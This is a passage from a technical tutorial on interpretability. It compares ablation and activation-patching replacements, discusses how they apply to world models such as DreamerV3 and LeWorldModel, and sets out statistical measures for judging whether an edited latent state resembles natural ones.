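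Another method adds Gaussian noise, usually to the embeddings of the important words in a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower". The researcher then restores one component at a time to its original value and checks which ones bring back the answer "Paris". The noise is typically three times as large as the normal variation in the embeddings, so the layers receive inputs unlike any in training. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 paper on a method for testing explanations of how a network works, warns that noise can also be too weak and may have no effect on a much larger activation.

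Mean ablation replaces $a(x)$ with $\mu$. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that this deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt in the dataset calls for a name, the mean still encodes that a name comes next. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the differences between inputs in the dataset matter, so the result depends on which dataset is used. The mean may also be a value the component never takes.

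Resample ablation replaces a component's value with $a(x')$, its value on another input $x'$ chosen at random. This tests whether the component's value has to match the input. As with any patch, the new value may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose searching for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

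$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds the constant $a^*$, starting from the mean. The resulting loss measures how well the model could have done without any information from the component. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term. But the formula doesn't keep $a^*$ near natural values.

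The last option is a matched donor, an input that differs from the original in one chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A donor about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while a donor with the same sentence in Italian shows where it handles the language. A matched donor tends to keep the model closest to its natural distribution, but someone has to construct it. Li and Janson note that this can be hard even for simple changes. Adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so the patched values no longer line up. Video frames of a game line up better than sentences, although two games can reach the same situation at different times.

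### Results that change with the replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the key words with swapping them for similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". To find the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than with swapped words, where it almost disappeared.

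They then turned to GPT-2 Small and the task described earlier, in which the model must name Mary, not John. Some heads copy whichever name they attend to. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the heads attended to the other name in the same way. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, which suggests that noise disrupted the heads themselves as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that control them fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one head appear to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps.

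Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible, though they call their evidence tentative. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since swaps produced the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

Li and Janson used the same names task to compare replacements on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. They measured damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after ablation. They also checked how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched donors, where random new names replaced the originals.

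| Replacement | Mean damage | Rank correlation with matched donors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched donor | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Li and Janson explain the gap by distinguishing deletion, which removes information the model needed, from spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or give it contradictory information of a kind it never received in training. The optimal constant deletes everything that the other input-independent methods delete, so their extra damage must come from spoofing. On this account, most of the "importance" that zero, mean and resample ablation measure for a typical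 component comes from the false information they insert.

The rank correlation is better evidence for the method than the low damage, which isn't evidence by itself because the constant was chosen to minimize it. Li and Janson concede that an optimized constant might get the model to perform the task through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. Such a mechanism would be a hidden pathway in the earlier sense, and it would make an important component look dispensable.

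In a May 2026 experiment on the language model Gemma 2 2B, zero ablation and mean ablation gave conflicting results for a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zero-ablating one attention head cut the feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The first result alone would suggest that the head drives the feature. The head may still matter through its constant part, $\mu$, which only zero ablation removes, but a constant can't indicate whether a word is a repeat. The two methods agreed on a different feature, which fell by about 30% under both when another head was ablated. The experiment covered one layer and didn't try resampling.

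Whole circuits (sets of connections that suffice for some behaviour) can fail in the same way. The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) work when the connections outside them carry values from a corrupted prompt. When those connections carried mean values instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, though one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the choice of replacement grows with the number of connections replaced, which is a reason to edit only as much of a latent state as the claim requires.

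Better experimental design can reduce the problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 Small for backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. Ablating each head alone identified the backups with scores from 0.603 (zero replacement) to 0.753 (mean replacement), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for how heads compensate for each other, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement.

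Two kinds of ablation can sometimes give different answers about a connection and both be right, because "the ablation partly determines the task," as Miller and colleagues write. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when it is resampled, because nothing changes, but essential when it is zeroed, because the positions are lost. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but all three were perfect once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

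Breakout has constants of this kind too, since the side walls never move. If part of the latent state stores the walls, swapping in that part from another Breakout game has no effect, but setting it to zero might stop the ball from bouncing.

A circuit can also change while the mechanism stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on the same kind of words, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things.

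### Is the mean just a cheap form of resampling?

One argument is that nobody should want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling. Let $f(x, y)$ be the model's output when the component under test holds $y$ and everything else comes from input $x$. A natural way to ask what happens without the component's information is to average the output over typical values of $y$. Mean ablation averages $y$ first:

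$$\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)] \quad \text{against} \quad f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$$

The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $y$, but can otherwise be far apart. Suppose $y$ is $-1$ when the ball is at the left wall and $+1$ when it's at the right wall, and a later layer computes $y^2$ to detect whether the ball is near a wall. Every resampled value gives 1, but the mean gives 0, so the rest of the network computes as if the ball were in the centre.

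Using the mean takes no less compute than using a single resampled value, because both just overwrite one stored vector with another. Resampling takes more compute only when the researcher averages over many donor inputs. A more serious concern is that a value from a single donor pushes the model towards that donor's answer. Li and Janson give the example of a model that chooses between two answers and relies entirely on one component. Deleting the component's information should leave the model at 50% for each answer, a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the input with the other answer makes the model certain of the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

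Using many donors fixes this if the researcher averages the model's outputs before calculating the loss, but not if the researcher calculates a loss for each donor and averages the losses. The model is right for half the donors and wrong for the other half, so its average output is 50% again. In Breakout, it would therefore make sense to average the agent's action probabilities over the donors before comparing them with the original.

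Redwood Research defends resampling because a value from a random input tests what researchers usually mean when they say a component doesn't matter. They mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, and rarely that the model would work without it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* adds that substituting a mean can help or hurt performance by luck. If an off-distribution mean happens to push a model's predictions up, the ablation looks harmful where the predictions are already too high and helpful where they are too low.

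The appendix also describes a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses the first two modules and falls back on the third if the second is off. If the second module's output is set to zero, the third takes over and the second looks useless. A resampled value instead gives the model wrong information, and the resulting damage shows that the model was relying on the second module. Li and Janson might count some of that damage as spoofing. Both descriptions are accurate, and the more useful measurement depends on whether the question is what the model uses now or what it could do without.

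*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that resampling can also fail to reject a false explanation when errors cancel across the dataset.

A constant is still useful because it gives the same result each time and doesn't favour any one donor's answer. Li and Janson show that the mean is close to the best constant under squared error if the rest of the computation is roughly linear in the component. Miller and colleagues recommend mean ablation for finding the circuit that identifies the right name given that a name comes next, and zero ablation for also including the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all.

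### Averages of latent states

Some of these methods work badly in world models, and replacing a latent with the mean is the clearest case. Suppose the ball has just bounced behind the bricks and could now be far to the left or far to the right. If the latent state encodes position linearly, the average of the two possibilities encodes a ball in the middle, where it can't be. If the encoding is curved, the average may encode two faint balls or none. Velocities have the same problem, since the average of a ball moving left and a ball moving right is a ball moving straight up or down. We can measure how improbable such a state is, but its meaning is wrong whatever the result.

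The mean of DreamerV3's categorical codes isn't a valid code. The model represents a choice among three options as $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1)$. If the options occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the mean is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, which the model never samples. It also never samples a vector of zeros, which selects no option, or a code with Gaussian noise added.

Rounding each code to its most common option makes every code legal, but their combination may not be. Suppose three binary codes take only the combinations $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, equally often. Each code is 1 two-thirds of the time, so rounding gives $(1,1,1)$, which never occurs.

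An optimal constant has to respect the same restriction, so the search should be limited to legal codes. A constant that preserves the next frame may still leave the memory in a bad state ten frames later, so $L$ should cover as much of the rollout as the claim does.

Averaging separately at each time step creates a smaller problem, because the average at a late step may come from a single recording. If only one recorded Breakout game lasts 5,000 frames, the "average" state at frame 5,000 is just that game's state. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each prompt position, and noticed that the mean at the last position would have come from the longest prompt alone and so would have identified that prompt. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

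### Resampling parts of a state

Resampling avoids illegal codes, because every value comes from a real state. But it matters whether the researcher draws the codes together or separately. Take 16 binary codes arranged in eight pairs, where the two codes in a pair always agree and each pair is 0 or 1 equally often. If the researcher draws all 16 codes independently, each pair agrees with probability ½, so all eight agree with probability

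$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

The other 99.6% of draws break at least one pair, and the average draw breaks four. Checking the codes one at a time would not reveal the broken pairs, because each code's value is legal and occurs at its usual frequency. This is a discrete form of the coordinate-swapping problem from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

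DreamerV3 itself draws its codes independently from probabilities set by the memory $h_t$ and the image, so any agreement between codes has to come from those probabilities. The 1% uniform mixture produces some stray codes. With 32 codes of 16 options, and a network otherwise certain of every code, about 26% of steps would contain at least one stray code, but fewer than one in 4,000 would contain four or more. The dynamics have therefore been trained on some steps with a single stray code, but on almost none with the damage that independent resampling does.

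The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats drawing values together and drawing them separately as tests of different hypotheses. Separate draws test the stricter hypothesis that even the correlations between the values don't matter. By default, the method takes all the unimportant inputs to a given part of the network from the same donor, so they keep some of their usual correlations.

The new value can also be chosen to fit the rest of the latent state. Let $A$ be the part that the researcher replaces and $B$ the part that stays. Marginal resampling draws the new value from $p(A)$, using any state in the dataset. Conditional resampling draws it from $p(A \mid B)$, using only states that agree with the recipient on $B$. This fits the new value to $B$, but it may barely change $A$ because, as Li and Janson point out, the values inside a network nearly determine one another. In the paired example,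 fixing one code of a pair leaves only one possible value for the other, so resampling returns the old value.

The researcher therefore has to condition on only some of the variables, and it is sensible to choose those that aren't under study. To test the ball, the donors should match the recipient's paddle, bricks and score but differ in where the ball is. The exact pattern of missing bricks may rarely recur, so the match has to be approximate. *Causal Scrubbing* makes the opposite comparison, choosing donors that agree on the variable a component supposedly represents. If part of the state represents only the ball's position, copying that part from a donor with the ball in the same place and everything else different should leave the agent's action unchanged.

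A researcher can also restrict donors to those that share the recipient's history. With access to the game, they can save it, replay from that point with different joystick moves, and take donors from the branches. The branches share every frame up to the split, so their memories should contain the same bricks and score up to that point. A late split gives close matches but little variety, since the ball can't cross the screen in two frames, while an earlier one adds variety along with more unwanted differences from the recipient.

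In Dreamer, one can also condition on the memory alone by replacing the posterior sample $z_t$ with a fresh draw from the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. This removes what the latest image added and keeps what the model predicted, so it tests whether the agent needed that frame. During a rollout without images, the replacement is another sample the model could have drawn.

### When a natural donor meets the wrong memory

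Even a complete, natural $z_t$ from a donor game can be wrong for the recipient. Dreamer's encoder infers $z_t$ from both the memory and the image, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents this as the reason it copes with situations that are ambiguous from a single frame. The meaning of the donor's codes may therefore depend on the donor's memory. For instance, if that memory already contained the ball's position, the donor's $z_t$ might record only that the ball is at the predicted position. Combined with the recipient's memory, the same codes would then indicate the ball's old position, and the edit would fail to move it.

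The reverse mismatch can also occur, where $z_t$ clearly encodes a ball on the left while $h_t$ encodes one that was on the right a frame ago. This combination is unnatural even though each part is natural by itself. Encoding the donor's image with the recipient's memory at least produces codes suited to that memory, although the ball still seems to jump. Copying $h_t$ as well removes the conflict, but that is the whole-state copy described earlier, which changes far more than the ball.

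Closer donors reduce these conflicts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that interactions between the patched value and its surroundings produce part of the measured patching effect, and that this part grows with the distance between the old and new activations. A donor with the ball slightly to the left would therefore give a cleaner estimate than one with the ball at the far wall, as long as the difference is large enough to change the agent's move. The effect of a patch can fade over time. Yao and colleagues used a reference patch to raise STORM's terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%, but eight steps later accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the patch.

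| Replacement | Question it answers | Main risk in a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What can the model do if this part contributes nothing? | Zero may be an extreme value, and for categorical codes it isn't a code |
| Gaussian noise | Which parts can restore the behaviour after corruption? | Noise can disrupt the mechanism, or leave information behind |
| Mean | Do differences between states in this dataset matter? | The mean may encode an impossible scene or an illegal code |
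| Optimal constant | How well could the model do without this part's information? | The constant may work through a hidden pathway, or fail later in the rollout |
| Resample from the whole dataset | Does this part have to match the current situation? | The new value may contradict the rest of the state |
| Resample among states that match on other variables or history | Does the variable under study matter, with the rest held roughly fixed? | Few donors match, and too strict a match returns the old value |
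| Matched donor | Does this particular difference change the behaviour? | The donor may differ in other ways, or its codes may not fit the recipient's memory |
| Whole donor state | What does the model do in the donor's situation? | Everything changes at once, so the effect has no single cause |

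## Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones

Before running the model forward from an edited state, a researcher can check how unusual that state is. The usual measures all compare it with natural states, so the researcher first runs the unedited model on many ordinary games and saves its latent states as a reference set. The measures often disagree, and a state can pass one easily but fail another by a huge margin.

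### Two coordinates that vary together

The simplest check is to test each coordinate of the state separately. If coordinate $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in the reference set, an edited value $h_i$ is $|h_i - \mu_i|/\sigma_i$ standard deviations from the mean, and anything beyond 2 or 3 is unusual. A few hundred reference states are enough, but this check doesn't measure how the coordinates vary together.

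Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with an illustrative correlation of 0.95. They could be the positions of two objects that usually move together, such as the arm and the block it pushes in Push-T, one of the tasks used to train LeWorldModel. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli points out that the block never moves alone in the training data. An edit changes the first coordinate from −1 to 1.5 and leaves the second at −1. Neither value is unusual, but when the first coordinate is 1.5, the second is nearly always between 0.8 and 2.

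The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. With $\mu$ as the mean of the natural states and $\Sigma$ as their covariance matrix, its square is

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

For two coordinates $x$ and $y$ with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 2.85 + 1}{0.0975} \approx 62.6$$

If natural states follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of them score below 5.99, and fewer than one in ten trillion score above 62.6. The original state, (−1, −1), scores about 1.0.

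Moving both coordinates to 1.5 gives a score of about 2.3, which passes easily, even though this edit moves the state farther (3.5 units instead of 2.5). The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how far the edited state lies from natural ones. But this edit moves the arm and the block together, so it can't show what the model does when only the arm moves.

### From two coordinates to 192

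LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers, and its regulariser, the loss term that shapes the embeddings, pushes them toward a standard Gaussian. In that distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ is the squared length of the vector. It averages 192, and 95% of states score below about 225. If an edit sets one coordinate to 5, a value that fewer than one in a million natural states would reach, $D^2$ rises only to about 216. The edit passes the 95% threshold because the increase is small relative to the ordinary variation in the other 191 coordinates.

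Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar problem when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect images unlike an image classifier's training data. Keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked badly for others, and a detector's designer doesn't know which kind it will encounter.

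Someone editing a latent state chooses the direction of the edit, so they can measure the distance from natural states along that direction as well as over the whole state. It's important to fix the direction in advance, because every state looks extreme along some direction.

The range check should also allow for some unusual coordinates. If the 192 coordinates are independent, a natural state has on average about two outside their central 99% range, so a rule that allows none would reject roughly 85% of natural states. A better check counts the unusual coordinates and compares the count with that of natural states.

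Mahalanobis distance also treats the natural states as one ellipsoidal cloud. If they lie on a bent sheet, the empty space inside the bend looks perfectly normal. Nearest-neighbour distance follows the shape of the sheet more closely:

$$d_k(h) = \lVert h - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state in the reference set. This set must be large, because a natural region with no recorded states looks empty. The measure also assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that LeWorldModel's regulariser shapes the distribution as a whole but does not guarantee that distance has a consistent meaning locally. The same distance could correspond to a large change to the scene in one region and almost no change in another.

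The appendix to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes two refinements. One fits a flat surface through neighbouring natural states and measures the edited state's distance from it. The other rebuilds the edited state as a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1, and measures the error. Both can detect a state that has left the sheet of natural states. But the flat surface extends indefinitely and the weights can be negative, so a state pushed along the surface, far past every natural state, can still score close to zero.

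The Earth Mover's Distance, introduced earlier, compares two whole sets of states:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_j \rVert$$

The $h_i$ are natural states, the $\hat{h}_j$ are edited ones, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves from $h_i$ to $\hat{h}_j$. Grant and colleagues used sets of 1,000 and 2,000 states for two of their three methods. The result is an average over the set, so one terrible edit among a thousand good ones barely changes it. The measure also ignores which game each state belongs to. Shuffling whole latent states among the recorded games would give a distance of exactly zero, even though almost every game would then have the wrong ball, bricks and score.

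### Setting the threshold

The cut-offs of 5.99 and 225 come from a textbook formula, which assumes that natural states are Gaussian and that the researcher knows their true mean and covariance. The Gaussian assumption may fail even for LeWorldModel. Maes and colleagues suggest that very simple environments have too little variety for the encoder to match a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

The second assumption matters even when the natural states really are Gaussian. If the researcher estimates the mean and covariance from 1,000 independent states, new natural states will have an average $D^2$ of about 238, which is high enough to fail the textbook test.

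It is safer to take the threshold from natural states that played no part in the fitting. The researcher computes the mean and covariance on some games, scores states from other games, and uses the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. It's also possible to calculate a p-value for each edit:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out scores at least as extreme as the edit's}}{1 + \text{number of held-out scores}}$$

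The reference and held-out sets should be split by game, not by frame. Neighbouring frames are so alike that a held-out frame would otherwise nearly always have a close copy in the reference set, which would make the threshold too strict. For the same reason, a natural state's baseline nearest-neighbour distance should be measured only to states from other games.

This method fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution, but doesn't measure how many bad edits the test misses. Running several tests raises the overall false-alarm rate, so with six measures and a 5% threshold for each, up to 30% of natural states could fail at least one. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, avoid this with their two measures by converting each score into a percentile and setting a single threshold for the higher of the two. They prove that this controls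 the false-alarm rate, and it requires no examples of abnormal data.

### High density is not the same as typical

Another option is to fit a model that gives every state a probability density, $p(h)$, and reject states where the density is low. A simple version, kernel density estimation, places a small Gaussian bump on each of the $n$ reference states $x_j$ and adds them up:

$$\hat{p}(h) \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h - x_j\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

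The bandwidth $b$ sets the width of the bumps. A more powerful version is a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible map between the data and a standard Gaussian. Deep density models need far more data than the other measures. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) assumes more than 25,000 training examples.

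Rejecting states with low density can fail even if the density model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 192 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it because vastly more sequences have around 115 heads. A standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions behaves the same way. Its density is highest at zero, but there is far more volume farther out, so natural states lie about $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$ from the centre, with 95% of them between 12.5 and 15.2.

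Density and distance checks can fail to detect an unnatural state produced by mean ablation. If LeWorldModel's latents match their Gaussian target, their mean is zero, so mean-ablating the whole state gives a vector of zeros. This vector has the highest possible density, about $10^{41}$ times that of a typical natural state, and the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance, 0. Nearest-neighbour distance can also fail to detect it, because the zero vector is about 13.9 from a typical natural state, while two unrelated natural states are about 19.6 apart.

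| State in a 192-dimensional standard Gaussian | Largest coordinate (ignoring sign) | $D^2$ | Log density relative to a typical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | about 3 | usually 155 to 232 | usually −20 to +18 |
| Natural, with one coordinate set to 5 | 5 | about 216 | about −12 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | +96 |
| All zeros except for one coordinate of 13.9 | 13.9 | about 192 | about 0 |

The remedy for the third row is to reject states that score too low as well as too high, but this test isn't very sensitive. Mean-ablating ten of the 192 coordinates only lowers $D^2$ to about 182, well within the natural range.

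The figure of 13.9 also depends on the model's training. Liu, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning*, trained LeWorldModel on robot manipulation tasks and found that its latents lie close to the predicted distance from zero. They then trained a version that applies the regulariser only to changes within a window of four frames. This version was better for robot control, but the distribution of its latent lengths was wide and had several peaks, so a test based on 13.9 would reject many of its natural states.

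### Failures of learned density models

Density models can perform badly at detecting unfamiliar images. Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles), assigns higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data. In one test, a house number scored higher than a CIFAR-10 photo in about 94% of pairs. Nalisnick and colleagues also report that a model of clothing images assigned its highest density to an all-black image, which the model never generated.

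They blame the difference between high density and typicality, and propose a two-sided test. For a single state, it asks for

$$\left| -\log p(h) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data and $\epsilon$ comes from held-out data. This test caught several of the well-known failures, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between density models.

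Other researchers dispute the diagnosis and blame errors in the density models. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that the problem can arise even with a perfect density model. One reason is that density is probability divided by volume, so a rare kind of state can have high density if an encoder squeezes it into a tiny region.

The typicality test can also miss unnatural states, as the last row of the table shows. A state with all its length in one coordinate has a typical density, but no natural state has a coordinate anywhere near 13.9. Bomatter and colleagues fix this by testing more than the density. They use a flow to map an image back to Gaussian noise, then treat the resulting numbers as a sample. One statistic tests whether the numbers follow a bell curve, and another tests whether they are correlated. On standard image benchmarks,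 this method beat both plain likelihood and the typicality test.

One could apply these two statistics directly to LeWorldModel's latents, which should already look like Gaussian noise, and they would catch the state in the last row. But the correlation statistic depends on the order of the numbers, which reflects pixel position in an image but is arbitrary in a latent vector. A threshold from held-out states would still give the right false-alarm rate, but the test might have little power to detect a bad edit.

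Typicality remains in use. *SCOPED* (2025), a detector for diffusion models, is based on it and also takes its threshold from ordinary data.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested flows on 47 tabular datasets and 10 sets of image and text embeddings. They counted a flow as failing only if most of the other detectors clearly beat it, and this was rare. On the tabular data, the flow had the best average AUROC of the 14 methods, at 0.86. They attribute the difference from images, where flows do worse, to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. A latent state of 192 numbers resembles an embedding more than an image, so density models may work better on latent states than their failures on images suggest. But on some of the embedding sets, the flow was hardly better than chance, and none of the datasets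 contained edited states.

### Whether the state fits its history

A state can be common in the dataset and still be nearly impossible at a given point in a particular game. This matters most in a recurrent model, because the next step combines the latent with the memory.

Suppose the two coordinates in the earlier example are one latent variable's values at successive time steps, again with a correlation of 0.95. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) models LeWorldModel's latents in roughly this way, as standard Gaussian overall but dependent on the previous latent. If the previous value was −1, the next one has a mean of −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.31. If a researcher sets the next value to 1.5, it is only 1.5 standard deviations from the dataset's mean, but 7.8 of these smaller standard deviations from the mean predicted from the previous value.

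In the original LeWorldModel, Liu and colleagues found that variation within four-frame windows made up less than about 25% of the total variance. States near a given moment therefore have at most about half the standard deviation of the whole dataset, so a threshold based on the whole dataset is much too loose for them.

Dreamer's prior provides a conditional measure directly. With 32 categorical codes, it is

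$$\log p(z_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{32} \log p(z_{t,i} \mid h_t)$$

The researcher needs no extra model, only held-out games to set the threshold. In DreamerV3 with 16 options per code, the uniform mixture keeps every option's probability at or above $0.01/16$, so a single code can't lower the total by more than 7.4. If the memory determines every code apart from this mixture, only about 4% of natural steps have two or more codes that differ from the determined option, so a 95% threshold would allow an edit to change one code but not two. Because of the minimum probability, the score also can't distinguish an impossible code from a very unlikely one, as both get −7.4.

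LeWorldModel predicts a single embedding, $\hat{z}_t$, instead of a distribution. *VJEPA* (2026) shows how to interpret the error of such a prediction as a conditional density, if the errors are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction:

$$-\log p(z_t \mid \text{history}) = \frac{\lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The researcher can estimate $\sigma^2$ from prediction errors on held-out games. This measure is unreliable when the future is uncertain. In the earlier case of a ball hidden behind the bricks, the best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible embeddings. That average can score better than any real outcome.

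*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that conditioning on the current state helps. It aims to detect a world model's own mistakes, which can look statistically ordinary and still be impossible from the current state. It trains a network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted state is from any plausible successor of the current one. The network distinguished the more accurate half of the world model's predictions from the less accurate half with an AUROC of 0.801 in one navigation task and 0.691 in another. A single Gaussian that ignored the current state scored 0.648 and 0.631. The Gaussian also ignored correlations between coordinates, so some of the gain may come from a better density model rather than from conditioning.

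An edited state can get a poor conditional score without being malformed, because real events can be surprising too. When Maes and colleagues showed LeWorldModel videos in which objects suddenly teleported, its prediction error rose significantly in all three environments they tested. The encoder produced the latents for those videos from actual images, but they would fail a conditional test. An edit that moves the Breakout ball across the screen should fail it as well. It is more useful to compare the edited state's score with that of the native counterfactual state, which here is the latent the encoder forms from the same memory and a frame with the ball in its new place. If the edited state scores much worse, the edit has changed something besides the ball.

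The conditional measure doesn't work for edits to the memory, because $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ takes the edited $h_t$ as given. The model computes $h_t$ deterministically, so it gives no distribution to compare the edited value with. For these edits, researchers have to use Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, ideally with reference states that have a similar recent history.

### What to report

A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the arm and block example, a useful report would give the edited state's score (62.6), the score before the edit (1.0), and the median (1.4) and 95th percentile (6.0) for held-out natural states. For a batch of edits, the share that scores above the 95th percentile is more informative than the average score, and readers can compare it with the 5% of natural states that score that high.

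For the Earth Mover's Distance, the baseline is the distance between two sets of natural states, each as large as the edited set. This distance is not zero, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. Grant and colleagues compared their original natural states with the natural states that the edits were meant to imitate. This is better than splitting one natural set at random, because the baseline then includes the intended change, as the comparison with edited states does. They also report their software settings, which affect the scale of the result.

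The reference states should match the edited state in kind. Under the class-based definition of divergence given earlier, an edit meant to put the ball on the left needs reference states with the ball on the left. An edit made during a rollout needs reference states from unedited rollouts, a similar number of steps after the last observation. Alrasheed and colleagues had to make a similar correction because even accurate predictions looked slightly unusual next to states encoded from real images. Without this matching, a researcher might blame the edit for divergence that the model produces without any edit.

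## Decoding the edited state

Distance measures show how unusual an edited state is, but not what it represents. To find out, researchers decode the state into a picture or a list of estimated quantities, such as positions and angles.

### The check, step by step

1. Decode the edited state into an image, or read it with probes.
2. Confirm the intended change, for instance that the ball is now on the left.
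3. Confirm that nothing else changed.
4. Encode the decoded image again and measure how far the result is from the edited state.

Decoding the edited state is uninformative if researchers use the same probe to make the edit and to check it. A linear probe estimates a quantity as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the state. Adding $\alpha\hat{w}$ to $h$, where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, changes the estimate by exactly $\alpha\lVert w \rVert$ for any model and any state. Researchers should therefore check the edit with a separately trained readout, after confirming that the readout is accurate on natural states outside its training data.

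The third step measures selectivity, or how much an edit changes its target compared with everything else. One way to write it is

$$S = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\text{average of } |\Delta_j| \text{ over the other quantities } j}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a change in a readout, divided by that quantity's usual standard deviation so that pixels and degrees are comparable. A score near 1 means that the edit moved everything about equally. The ratio can mislead. If the ball moves by 2 standard deviations, one of 20 other quantities also moves by 2, and the rest stay still, the score is a splendid 20. It's better to report the target's change and the largest side effect as well.

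Some side effects are also correct, such as the change in the ball's distance from the paddle that necessarily follows from moving the ball. Liu and Chen therefore let quantities calculated from the edited variable change immediately, and require only the variables that the edit should leave alone to stay stable. The researcher should list those variables before making the edit.

The fourth step gives the round-trip residual:

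$$u_r = \lVert z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(z)) \rVert$$

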